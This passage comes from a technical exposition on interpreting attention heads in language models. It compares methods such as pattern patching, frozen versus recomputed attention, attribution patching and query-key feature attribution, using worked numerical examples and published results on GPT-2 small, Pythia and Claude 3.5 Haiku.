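Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found the same head while studying how models choose between a remembered fact and a stated falsehood. In a prompt like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the fact is Apple and the falsehood is Google. GPT-2 small chose the stated word in 96% of 10,000 such prompts. The two heads that most favoured the fact, L10H7 and L11H10, attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its logit. Ortu and colleagues had expected such heads to attend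 to the subject, where they thought the model stores the fact. Removing both heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

They then multiplied the last position's attention weight on the false word by five in these two heads. This raised the share of factual answers, such as "Apple" when the false word was "Google", from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, the same change in three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

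Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention weights on "Google" by five after the softmax and left all the others as they were, so no source lost attention when "Google" gained it. A weight of 0.4 would have become 2.0, which no softmax can produce. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a message at five times its normal strength, not competition for attention. The design is still informative about how the stated word loses, because it rules out redistribution within the edited heads as the cause.

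A later replication supports this reading but makes the headline numbers look less general. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that GPT-2 small could recall the fact in only 5,179 of the original 10,000 prompts. On a properly filtered set of 6,098 prompts that they built, the share of factual answers rose from 5% to 46%, close to the original result. In Llama 3.1 8B, their attempts to disable or strengthen the most influential heads raised the share only from 15% to 22%.

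The most revealing case was a change of wording. When the second sentence asked a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the fact about half the time without any intervention. Multiplying the weights by five then changed the answers as follows:

| GPT-2 small, 4,329 questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered fact | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| Stated falsehood | 2,171 | 175 |
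| Some other word | 0 | 1,403 |

Nearly 2,000 false answers disappeared, but factual answers rose by only 593. The heads had made the stated word less likely without making the fact much more likely, and in most of the affected questions some third word replaced the stated one. Dotsinski and colleagues report 94% factual answers after the change, but that figure counts only the first two rows, and the share across all questions is 64%.

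The subject matter of the prompts also contributed to the original result. Over half of the original prompts were about cars or computers, and nearly all of these named a product that begins with its maker's name, such as "Honda Aviator". The correct word was therefore often still available in the prompt after the heads had suppressed the false one. In most other subject areas, the false word still won after the intervention. So a rise in factual answers doesn't by itself show that the model's memory of the fact had been competing for attention.

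### Combinations that never occur in the model

A pattern-patched run combines attention weights from one text with values from another, and training may never have produced anything like this combination. In the example, the patch lowers the weight on B's message from its normal 0.4 to 0.143, which is probably harmless. The reverse patch raises the weight on the neutral word from its normal 0.143 to 0.4. If that word contributes, say, 2 to a third answer per unit of attention, its contribution grows from 0.29 to 0.8, and the third answer might win for reasons unrelated to A and B.

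The risk depends on how closely the two texts match. In Chinchilla's case, both questions had the same four letters, and the values at those letters varied little with the correct answer. The inserted attention pattern was therefore probably applied to much the same values as in its original text. Exchanging rows in the docstring model was more artificial. A later position's row can put weight on tokens that an earlier position cannot normally attend to, so moving the whole row to the earlier position gives it information from later tokens. Even texts that line up token by token may not be equivalent to a head. Heimersheim and Janiak replaced the keyword `param` with `arg`, expecting the two to be interchangeable, and then discovered that a first-layer head treats `param` specially.

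Averaging the patterns of many texts doesn't reliably solve this. If the weight on A is 0.9 in half the texts and 0.1 in the other half, the average is 0.5, which may be wrong for all of them. *Reversed Attention* (2024) tested whether attention maps inserted into GPT2-xl and OPT-1.3B could replace worked examples in the prompt. Averages of ordinary attention did not consistently improve accuracy, but maps from the backward pass, the calculation used to adjust a model during training, did about as well as the examples.

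Lieberum and colleagues warn that mixing activations from two prompts can have unintended effects. When they patched the two components of Chinchilla with the largest direct effect on the answer, the total effect was much smaller, and they had no satisfying explanation. Later components may also counteract the patch. If a patch makes an early head promote answer A more strongly, a copy-suppression head can attend to A's word and lower its logit again. In GPT-2 small, heads L10H7 and L11H10 produced 39% of the compensation that McDougall and colleagues measured after removing the name movers. The gain in the patched head can therefore be larger than the gain in the final answer.

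It helps to patch in both directions and to measure A's contribution at the patched head before looking at the output. If A gains 0.257 when the neutral row is patched in and loses 0.257 when B's row is patched in, the unnatural combination of pattern and values has not distorted A's contribution at that head. If the gain and loss differ, A's value has changed between the texts, and no single number describes the pattern's effect. If they match but the changes in the final logits don't, the difference must come from later layers.

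## Freezing or recomputing patterns after an upstream change

Pattern patching measures how much a head's attention matters to the answer, but it doesn't identify the earlier part of the model that caused this attention. To find it, a researcher can remove one upstream component, such as an earlier head or MLP, and run the rest of the model twice. The first run freezes the attention patterns of all later heads as they were before the removal, and the second recomputes them from the changed queries and keys. The frozen run shows the component's effect through values, and the difference between the two runs estimates its effect through patterns.

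### The paired test

The test takes three runs on the same text. The researcher runs the untouched model and saves the patterns of all heads after the component, then removes the component and overwrites each later pattern with the saved one. The last run removes the component again but leaves the patterns free. If $E$ is the change in answer A's logit relative to the untouched model, then

$$E_{\text{patterns}} = E_{\text{recomputed}} - E_{\text{frozen}}$$

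All three runs use the text with B, so the saved patterns always fit. Setting the component's output to zero is one way to remove it, but substituting its output on the neutral text is safer because this removes only what B's presence adds.

Suppose an upstream component in the running example only raises B's score from 0 to 1.39, by changing B's key. If the patterns are frozen, removing the component has no effect, and answer A's logit stays at 0.6. If they are recomputed, the head's row becomes 0.714, 0.143, 0.143, and the logit rises by 0.257. Pattern patching inserted this same row from the neutral text. Here the head computes it on the text with B, with only the upstream component removed, so the extra attention to B depended on that component.

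Components with other functions give different results:

| What the component does | Frozen | Recomputed | Through patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises B's score from 0 to 1.39 | 0 | +0.257 | +0.257 |
| Lowers A's score from 1.39 to 0 | 0 | +1.246 | +1.246 |
| Makes B's value lower answer A's logit by 1 per unit of attention | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Raises B's score from 0 to 1.39, and A's effect per unit of attention from 4 to 6 | −0.2 | −0.029 | +0.171 |

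The test separates an opposing message from suppression via redistribution. It doesn't separate crowding out from score lowering, since both give zero in the frozen run. The log-odds check on the recomputed row can still separate those two. The ratio of A's weight to the opening token's weight stays at 1 to 5 if the component only raised B's score, and rises to 4 to 5 if it lowered A's score.

The component in the last row of the table helps A through its value and hurts A by drawing attention to B. The paired test measures these two opposing effects separately, and they are about six or seven times as large as the −0.029 change in output from deleting the component. A researcher who looked only at that change might conclude that the component has nothing to do with A.

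That component also shows why the difference between the runs is only an estimate. For a single head, the frozen run gives the value term from the previous section, but the difference combines the pattern term with the interaction. If A had kept its original effect of 6, the regained attention would have contributed 0.257 instead of 0.171. A fourth run can measure this contribution directly by keeping the component and inserting the recomputed patterns. If the two estimates differ substantially, the researcher should report both.

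### From a thought experiment to attribution graphs

The frozen run comes from the two-run thought experiment of Elhage and colleagues. They distinguish three ways an earlier head can affect a later one, by changing its queries, keys or values. Freezing the patterns preserves the effect through values and removes the other two.

They justify this by arguing that once the amount of attention from a query position to a source is fixed, that source's effect on the output doesn't depend on the other sources. In the same passage they note that the attention pattern itself depends on all the sources together.

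Their best-known finding, the induction head, depends on one of the links that freezing cuts. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, the head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and raises the logit of "Sally". It does so because a head in an earlier layer has added information about the preceding token, "Aunt", to the position of "Sally". This information enters the induction head through its keys.

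In 2022, researchers at Anthropic removed single heads from small models to find which ones let a model use earlier text to predict later text. They kept the patterns of all later heads fixed and called this a pattern-preserving ablation. In models without MLPs, almost all of this ability appeared to come from induction heads. This is strong evidence about the heads that copy the token. But by design, the test misses the effect of an earlier head that only supplies keys. If a researcher removes that head and freezes the patterns, the induction head still attends to "Sally".

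The attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025 extend the frozen approach to models with MLPs, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximate the MLPs with a separately trained network of features, units that often correspond to a recognizable concept and of which only a few are active at a time. They then freeze the attention patterns, along with the number by which layer normalization divides the residual stream. With these fixed, the input $h_t$ to any feature $t$ is an exact sum:

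$$h_t = \sum_s f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $s$ runs over the earlier features, the token embeddings and the approximation errors, $f_s$ is the strength of each, and $w_{s \to t}$ is a constant for the given text. If information travels from $s$ to $t$ through an attention head, the head's attention weight is a factor in $w_{s \to t}$.

Ameisen and colleagues fixed the attention patterns to preserve this linearity. Each edge in the graph has a definite size, and the edges into a feature add up to its input. If the attention weights could change in response, A's contribution would also depend on B's key, and separate terms could no longer describe the result. They present this as work in two stages, first explaining what the model does given its attention patterns and later explaining the patterns.

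### What the graphs missed

Ameisen and colleagues write that fixed attention patterns make their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. It shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the word is in the text, but not why the model attended to that word. Researchers had already explained such attention in two-layer models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards in this respect.

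Their other example is a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They separately found three features that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features matter, but much of their proposed mechanism remained conjecture. This gap is central to questions about competition, because the graph would look much the same whether option B attracted attention or something had lowered the scores of the other two.

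Influence through attention is more likely in one of Ameisen and colleagues' successful graphs, where the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" have clear paths to the answer, but "National" has almost no influence on it. They suspect that "National" contributes mainly by changing where the model attends. The paired test could check this. If they are right, removing the features of "National" should have little effect when attention patterns are frozen and a larger effect when they are recomputed.

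Their own checks could not reveal such effects, since they held the attention patterns fixed in the interventions too. They changed a feature and measured whether later features and the output moved as the graph predicted. They acknowledge that direct edges are nearly guaranteed to agree with the measurements, because the intervention multiplies the same fixed numbers that the graph contains. Only the indirect effects further downstream are a real test. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first feature was 0.72. This is decent support for the graph as an account of the model with fixed attention, but it doesn't show what happens when attention patterns can change.

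Freezing the normalization hides another kind of competition. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model divides it by a measure of its size, so a component that writes a large vector weakens everything already there. If it doubles the size, later layers read the older contributions at half strength. Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture that models use this effect to make room for new information. In a paired test that freezes only attention, the frozen run would include this effect, and the researcher might mistake it for an opposing message. It's worth adding a run that also freezes the normalization.

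In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) also freeze attention when they build graphs that trace features through FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. They note that a graph therefore shows where information flows but not why the model attends there. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let attention respond when they test a graph, because they change the chosen features and run the rest of the model as usual.

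In one case they found a feature that is active on the word "dog" and has many negative edges to the features for cats. They tested it on 12 scenes with a dog, generating three images of each:

| Change to the features | Images with a cat |
|---|---|
| Dog features strongly reversed | 1 of 36 |
| Cat-suppressing feature strongly reversed | 0 of 36 |
| Both reversed, less strongly | 13 of 36 |

In the frozen graph, a negative edge represents a signal that passes through fixed attention patterns and opposes its target. The success of the combined change supports the idea that the feature suppresses cats, but it doesn't show that the feature does so through this signal, because reversing the feature could also have changed what the image positions attend to. Repeating the combined change with frozen attention would test this. If the cats still appeared about as often, the change in the signal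 would be enough to explain the result without any change in attention.

### When later heads compensate

Recomputing all the patterns also has a drawback, because later heads can make up for the change. Kamath and colleagues returned to the "Aunt Sally" sentence in July 2025 with a method for breaking attention scores down into features. They found that certain heads attend to "Sally" partly because of features that mark it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed those features only from the input to the keys of chosen heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

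This worked only when they changed roughly 3% to 10% of all heads at once. When they froze the patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many to get the same effect. They suspect what they call a "hydra head" effect, in which one head stops attending to a token and a head in a later layer starts attending to it instead.

This is an example of partial freezing. Some heads form new patterns and the rest keep their old ones. Suppose the running example has a second, later head that also reads A, but attends to it less when the first head already passes on a lot of A's message. Removing the component that raises B's score then has three possible results:

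| Patterns that can respond | Change in answer A's logit |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The first head's only | +0.257 |
| Both heads' | +0.057 |

If the later head's contribution had fallen a little further, the last figure would be zero. So a null result under full recomputation could mean either that the component never affected attention to A, or that it did so in one head and other heads cancelled the effect. The recomputed run is often enough to tell which. If A's weight and contribution rose in the suspected head but the final logit didn't rise, something later compensated. Freezing the later heads then shows how much the regained attention would have changed the logit without that compensation.

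The partly frozen run can show that B takes attention from A in a particular head, while the fully recomputed run shows whether the model's answer would change without the component. In the example with complete cancellation, B does take attention from A in that head, but the answer doesn't depend on the component, so it would be misleading to call the component the reason that answer A lost.

Partial freezing can also make an effect look too small, because it blocks every response of the frozen heads, including the ordinary steps by which a model uses what earlier heads have found. If a later head normally attends more to A after receiving the first head's output, freezing the later head leaves that contribution out of the measured effect. Kamath and colleagues' result suggests that compensation outweighed such reinforcement in their example. They mention it only in a footnote and leave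 closer study to later work, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens. Freezing attention also doesn't stop MLPs from compensating.

A researcher who doesn't know where the compensation happens can unfreeze the patterns one layer at a time. The test starts with all the patterns frozen, then lets them respond in the first layer after the change, then in the first two, and so on. The changes from step to step add up exactly to the total effect through patterns. Compensation would show up as a gain at one layer followed by a loss at a later one.

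### Estimating the effect with gradients

One paired test is cheap, but a search through every component is not. On a text of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could replace, each of which would need its own run. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It multiplies the change in each activation $n$ by the gradient, which is the rate at which the measured output $\mathcal{L}$ responds to a small change in it:

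$$\hat{I} = (n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

This takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass. A second backward pass that treats the attention patterns as constants gives an estimate for the frozen case, so the paired test can also be approximated with little compute.

Attribution patching is limited because a gradient describes only small changes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that the method misses many important queries and keys because the softmax is saturated. One source already has nearly all the attention, so a small change in its score has almost no effect. If only one key varies, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve. The gradient on the flat upper part is close to zero, even when a large change would sharply reduce the weight.

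The example shows how large the error can be. Suppose B's score without the component is 0, as before, but the component raises it so far that B has 99% of the attention:

| B's weight with the component | True gain for answer A on removal | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.257 | 0.333 |
| 0.99 | 0.847 | 0.063 |

At a weight of 0.4, the gradient overestimates the gain by about 30%, but at 0.99 its estimate is only 7% of the actual gain. The method is therefore least accurate on the heads where B draws the most attention away from A.

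Kramár and colleagues fix this by computing the softmax exactly and approximating only what comes after it. For each changed query, they combine it with the original keys, obtain the new attention weights $a_{\text{new}}$, and use the gradient with respect to the weights:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{query}} = (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

For a changed key, the estimate sums the same expression over all query positions that can read it. In the example with B at 0.4, removing the component changes the three weights by +0.214, +0.043 and −0.257. Answer A's logit depends only on A's weight and changes 6 times as much, so the estimate is 0.257. This is exact, as is the estimate for the saturated case. Computing the correction for all queries and keys takes less compute than two ordinary runs.

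They tested it by comparing the estimated ranking of components with their true ranking in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model. The uncorrected method ranked many influential queries and keys far too low, often ones whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot. Recomputing the softmax removed much of this error and accounted for most of the total improvement for the attention components in that test.

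The correction applies only to the estimates for queries and keys themselves. If an upstream MLP acts by changing a key, the estimate of the MLP's effect still uses the ordinary softmax gradient and can still be close to zero. Later heads' responses also remain approximate. A low estimate therefore doesn't show that a component has no effect.

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to decide which components to patch first, then patch the highest-ranked ones. This removes false positives, but it can take a very long time to reach an important component ranked near the bottom. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

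The other common error comes from cancellation. A component may raise the output directly and lower it through later layers by nearly the same amount. If the two effects are +1.00 and −0.95, the true total is 0.05, and a 5% error in the second effect can bring the estimate almost to zero. Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, which breaks up the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer's gradient is equivalent to holding that layer's output at its original value, so this is an approximate form of partial freezing that covers MLPs as well as attention. The method doesn't help when a component acts on A through both values and keys in the same head, because blocking that layer removes both effects.

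### Rescaling within one layer

A shortcut that takes less compute is to rescale the attention in one layer and ignore everything else that would change. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which studies which steps in a model's written reasoning influence later steps. Their main method deletes a step, reruns the whole model and records how much less probable the later steps become. The shortcut needs only one full run. It knocks out attention to the step being tested in every head of one layer, then passes the result through that layer's MLP to the output, skipping all later layers.

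The rescaling captures the attention that the deleted step had taken from others in that layer. It leaves out the step's effect on the keys and values of later steps, which Wei and colleagues knowingly neglect as second-order but which can be large. For example, if one step works out that a box holds 12 apples and the next step uses the number, the later step's values already contain information from the earlier one. The rescaling would also miss cases where the deleted step lowers a later token's attention score by changing that token's key.

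They compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by deleting up to 20% of the earlier steps in order of estimated importance. The scores measure how far the probability of the later steps fell, so a higher score means a better ranking:

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Full runs | One-layer shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 231 | 107 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 217 | 87 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 139 | 66 |
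| Qwen3-8B | 167 | 58 |

The shortcut reached only 35% to 47% of the full method's score, even though Wei and colleagues reported it for the best layer they found. Training the final part of the shortcut to imitate full runs helped in only one of the four models. The comparison somewhat favours the full method, because the evaluation deletes steps and reruns the model just as the full method does. It also can't show how much of the gap comes from the neglected keys and values, since the shortcut skips the later layers too. Letting the later keys and values change while still intervening in a single layer would separate these two causes.

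## Finding what raised or lowered the attention score

The paired test can show that an upstream component affects the answer through attention, but not whether it does so by changing a head's query or its keys. To find out, a researcher can give the head the query it would have had without the component, keep all its keys, and recompute the softmax. The reverse patch changes the keys and keeps the query.

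### Changing the query or the keys alone

Suppose that removing the component would change the query by $\Delta q$ and the key of source $j$ by $\Delta k_j$. The score of that source then changes by

$$\Delta s_j = \frac{\Delta q\cdot k_j \;+\; q\cdot \Delta k_j \;+\; \Delta q\cdot\Delta k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Patching only the query gives the first term, and patching only the keys gives the second. The third appears only when both change, and it can be large. If A's score falls by 1.10 because a feature in the query interacts with a feature in A's key, removing either feature restores the full 1.10. Adding the results of the two patches would give 2.20, twice the true effect.

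The stage at which the query is replaced also matters. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* replaces it after normalization and rotary position encoding, which rotates the vector according to its position in the text. The patch therefore carries over the exact vector used in the dot product. But if the new query came from a different position in the other text, the patch would also change the query's apparent distance from every key.

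In the running example, suppose an earlier head writes something to the query position that lowers A's score by ln 3, or 1.10, and leaves the other two scores alone. Removing that output from the query triples A's exponential, from 1 to 3:

| Change to the late head | Opening token | A | B | Logit of answer A | A's log-odds against the opening token | A's log-odds against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
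| None | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1.61 | −1.39 |
| Earlier head removed from the query | 0.417 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 1.5 | −0.51 | −0.29 |
| B blocked | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.61 | none |

A's log-odds rise by 1.10 against both other sources, as the log-odds check predicts when A's own score has changed. Blocking B in the late head also raises A's weight, but A still has a fifth of the opening token's weight. That result therefore gives no evidence that the earlier head is involved, and B isn't the cause, at least in this head.

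The scores before the softmax are still needed to rule out that the earlier head instead raised the scores of B and the opening token by 1.10 each. A change in the query could do this because the query enters every score in the row, whereas a change in A's key can move only A's score.

### The name movers' queries in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* patched queries to find GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers in the sentence about Mary and John. The name movers' values seemed simply to copy the name at each position, and the key at "Mary" probably holds little task-specific information because the name comes so early in the sentence. The query at the last word was therefore the remaining candidate to patch.

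The comparison sentences had the same wording but three unrelated names, none repeated. To test an earlier head, the researchers saved the activations from both sentences. They then reran the original sentence, replacing the tested head's output with its output from the comparison sentence and freezing every other head's output, and recorded the query each name mover would now compute. In a final run on the original sentence, they inserted these queries and recomputed the rest of the model. The name movers kept their keys and values but formed new attention patterns.

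This procedure, called path patching, excludes any influence that passes through another attention head on its way to the query, but not influence through the MLPs, which the researchers recomputed. They averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

The logit of "Mary" normally exceeds that of "John" by about 3.56, and the right name has the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. Patching any of four earlier heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (layer number, then head number), into the queries clearly reduced this lead. These are the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

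*MURANO* (2026) repeated the query patches for each name mover separately. The patches lowered the logit difference by 28.9% of the gap between the original and comparison prompts for head 9.9 and by 22.8% for head 10.0, but raised it by 4.9% for head 9.6. So the account holds for two of the three name movers, and patching all three together would not show this difference between them.

The final logits are also a poor measure of how much these heads matter, because other heads take over when these are disabled. *MURANO* replaced all three name movers' outputs with averages, and the logit difference only changed from 3.48 to 3.52. *Interpretability in the Wild* had reported a drop of only 5% in a similar test, and found eight backup heads that copy names once the usual ones are disabled.

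### A position signal and a name signal

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers' attention away from the word "John" or from the position where "John" first appeared. To separate these two signals, the researchers replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Using random names in the same positions kept the position signal but made the name signal irrelevant. Swapping the first two names kept the name signal but reversed the position signal. Making "Mary" the giver instead of "John" reversed both signals.

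The table gives the lead of "Mary" over "John" in logits:

| Name signal | Position signal original | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with an average error of about 7% of the original lead:

$$z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{name}}$$

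Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. $S_{\text{name}}$ works the same way, with 0 for an unrelated name. Reversing the position signal therefore lowers the lead of "Mary" by about 4.6 logits, more than twice the effect of reversing the name signal. The measured lead is above the formula's prediction in all six cells, by 0.28 on average, which suggests that the correct name has a small advantage that these signals don't control.

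When both signals reversed, the name movers attended to "John" and copied it. Most of the effect therefore probably went through attention, but the experiment replaced the heads' entire outputs, so it did not isolate the queries.

The position signal seems to encode how far apart the two mentions of "John" are. Lengthening the start of the sentence without changing that distance left the lead at 3.57. The S-inhibition heads apparently get the signal from heads at the second "John" that attend to the first "John" or to the word after it. Replacing those heads' outputs with ones that carried altered positions reproduced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the name reproduced less than 8% of it.

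### Switching attention with one component

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, traced the signal further, to individual components within heads. A head's value and output matrices combine into a single matrix, which they split into 64 components by singular value decomposition. Each component reads from one direction of the residual stream and writes to another. They computed from the weights alone how strongly each component's output feeds the query-key matrix of name mover 9.9. In each S-inhibition head, one or two components stood out. The strongest component in head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average.

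The measure was head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the strongest component of a single head generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, though deleting head 7.3's alone had little effect.

They then replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along the direction that one of its components writes, and varied the vector's length and sign. This was enough to switch the name mover's attention from one name to the other. Across 200 sentences, half of which had the correct name first, vectors at one end of the range reduced attention to the first name and vectors at the other end reduced attention to the second, regardless of which name was correct. Since the vector came from the model's weights, it contained no information about "Mary" or "John", which is strong evidence for a position signal independent of the names.

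Controlling attention only partly controlled the answer. When Merullo and colleagues swapped the signals in these directions between closely matched sentences, the right name lost 97.5% of its lead on average, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases. A direction optimized for this purpose did somewhat better, reducing the lead by 111.5% on average and switching the name in 45.1% of cases.

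The same signals limit how well the model can pick one item out of a longer list. In another task, GPT-2 small saw a list of objects, then the same list with one missing, and had to name the missing object. With three objects, Merullo and colleagues raised accuracy from 64% to 86% by setting three components according to the right answer's position. With eight objects, accuracy under this intervention reached about 51%, roughly what the model normally achieves with four. Beyond nine or ten objects, the range of settings that selected each object became small and fragmented. Because the intervention requires knowing the right answer's position, it tests the mechanism but isn't a practical remedy. It shows that an item can lose attention because the query doesn't single it out well enough, even if no competitor is unusually strong.

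Merullo and colleagues measure the difference between two attention weights, which doesn't show whether the S-inhibition heads lower John's score or raise Mary's.

### Causes in the keys

The keys also matter for some heads in the GPT-2 small circuit. At the second "John", induction heads attend to the word after the first "John". Patching into their keys at only that word identified two earlier heads, 2.2 and 4.11, which mostly attend to the preceding token, as the induction mechanism requires. Patching into the induction heads' queries had no significant effect.

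A component can also have opposite effects through keys and values. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 support the right answer through the S-inhibition heads' values but work against it through those heads' keys. Deleting either head would measure only the net effect.

Ruling out the name movers' keys in advance may have been too quick. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether the circuit also explains the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong. An expanded circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit did not. Patching the S-inhibition heads' altered contribution into the queries of the name-copying heads, including the negative and backup ones, made the original circuit reproduce 120 of these errors. Queries therefore account for most of them, but the study also finds that name-dependent outputs from early layers change the keys through which the model retrieves the right name.

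Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that comes close to pure score lowering. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say that all are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city.

The foreign city apparently gets the most attention because the country's own cities get low scores. After subtracting averages across countries and cities, the country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of foreign cities. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's query and key matrices turn a positive similarity into a negative one. Patching only to find what raises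 the foreign city's score would miss this. Because the averages were subtracted, the figures describe differences between cities, not whole scores. The pattern is also less clean in ordinary text.

In one such text, about a trip to Zambia, the same head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied features for Zambia from the name of a Zambian nonprofit to the position of that "a", where they became part of its key. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to 0.08. The median for 51 other African countries was 0.27, so the match with Zambia explains some of the drop but probably not all of it. The token at a position may be irrelevant to its score, and finding out what the head responds to requires patching the keys or breaking them down.

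### Splitting a score into pairs of features

QK attribution, the method by which Kamath and colleagues break scores down, approximates the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. If feature $f$ has strength $\alpha_f$ and direction $u_f$ at the query position, and feature $g$ has strength $\beta_g$ and direction $u_g$ at the source, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{f,g} \alpha_f\,\beta_g\,(W_Q u_f)\cdot(W_K u_g) \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

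Each pair raises or lowers the attention score. A researcher can rank the pairs by the size of their effect, then change one feature in the query or key input of chosen heads without changing those heads' values.

Kamath and colleagues used this to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" to the same question about red. They found two groups of heads that attend from the colour to "banana". Yellow paired with banana raises the scores of the "concordance" heads and lowers those of the "discordance" heads, while red paired with banana does the reverse. The concordance heads then pass on a signal for a plausible property, and the discordance heads pass on one for a mismatch. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of that.

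To test this, they kept the question about yellow but strengthened a feature for red and weakened one for yellow in the query input of both groups of heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of just one head from either group could also change the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. The same heads also seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

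These interventions show that the feature pairs control where the heads attend, but not that tokens compete for attention. The concordance and discordance heads support different answers, but each head has its own softmax, so attention that the discordance heads gain does not come from the concordance heads.

Their multiple-choice experiment comes closer. In the question about World War II, some heads attended to option B because of a "correct answer" feature in its keys. They weakened this feature at B's tokens, either alone or while adding it to A's or C's. Weakening it at B lowers B's score, while adding it to C raises C's score, so C competes more strongly for attention. Comparing the effect of both changes with that of adding the feature to C alone would show how much of B's lost attention is due to this competition.

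The running example shows why Kamath and colleagues can't yet pick out competition between positions automatically:

- A pair that lowers A's score by 1.10 appears in A's list as −1.10.
- A pair that raises B's score by 1.39 takes attention from A but does not appear in A's list at all.
- A pair that adds 2 to all three scores would top A's list, yet it changes no attention weight.

A researcher can compare the lists by hand, but a long text has thousands of sources. Luger and colleagues, who use the same kind of attribution, acknowledge a similar limitation: they examine each query-key pair separately, so they would miss any behaviour that arises from keys competing with one another.

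*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores into a part due to an item's order, a part due to the word itself and an unexplained remainder. If the directions for order and word overlap, the size of each part depends on which one the researcher removes first. Such a breakdown can suggest what to patch, but it is not the only way to divide the score.

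### From the average score to the whole row

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, include the competing tokens in the calculation. They look for the smallest sets of upstream components and directions such that the head would not have attended to a token if those components hadn't written in those directions. They call this attention-causal communication, or ACC. The candidate directions come from a singular value decomposition of the head's query-key matrix.

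Because the softmax is hard to divide among components, they replace it with a linear measure. Their poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* defines the relative attention to source $s$ among $n$ sources as

$$c_s = s_s - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq s} s_j$$

This is the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. In the example, it is −1.5 for A and +0.58 for B. A component that raises B's score by 1.39 now counts as −0.69 for A, so B crowding out A becomes visible. A component that adds 2 to every score counts as 0.

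But the average counts every other token equally, whether it has half the attention or almost none. If the example had a fourth token and a component lowered that token's score from −3 to −6, A's relative attention would rise by 1, as much as if A's own score had risen by 1. A's actual weight would rise only from 0.0995 to 0.1000. In a long text with many ignored tokens, the measure can overstate the effect of components that barely change attention.

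ACC++, the later version by Franco and colleagues, uses the full softmax row. Each candidate signal is what one component writes in one direction. If $C_{ij}$ is what signal $i$ adds to the score of source $j$, its importance for the attention to source $s$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_j C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt$$

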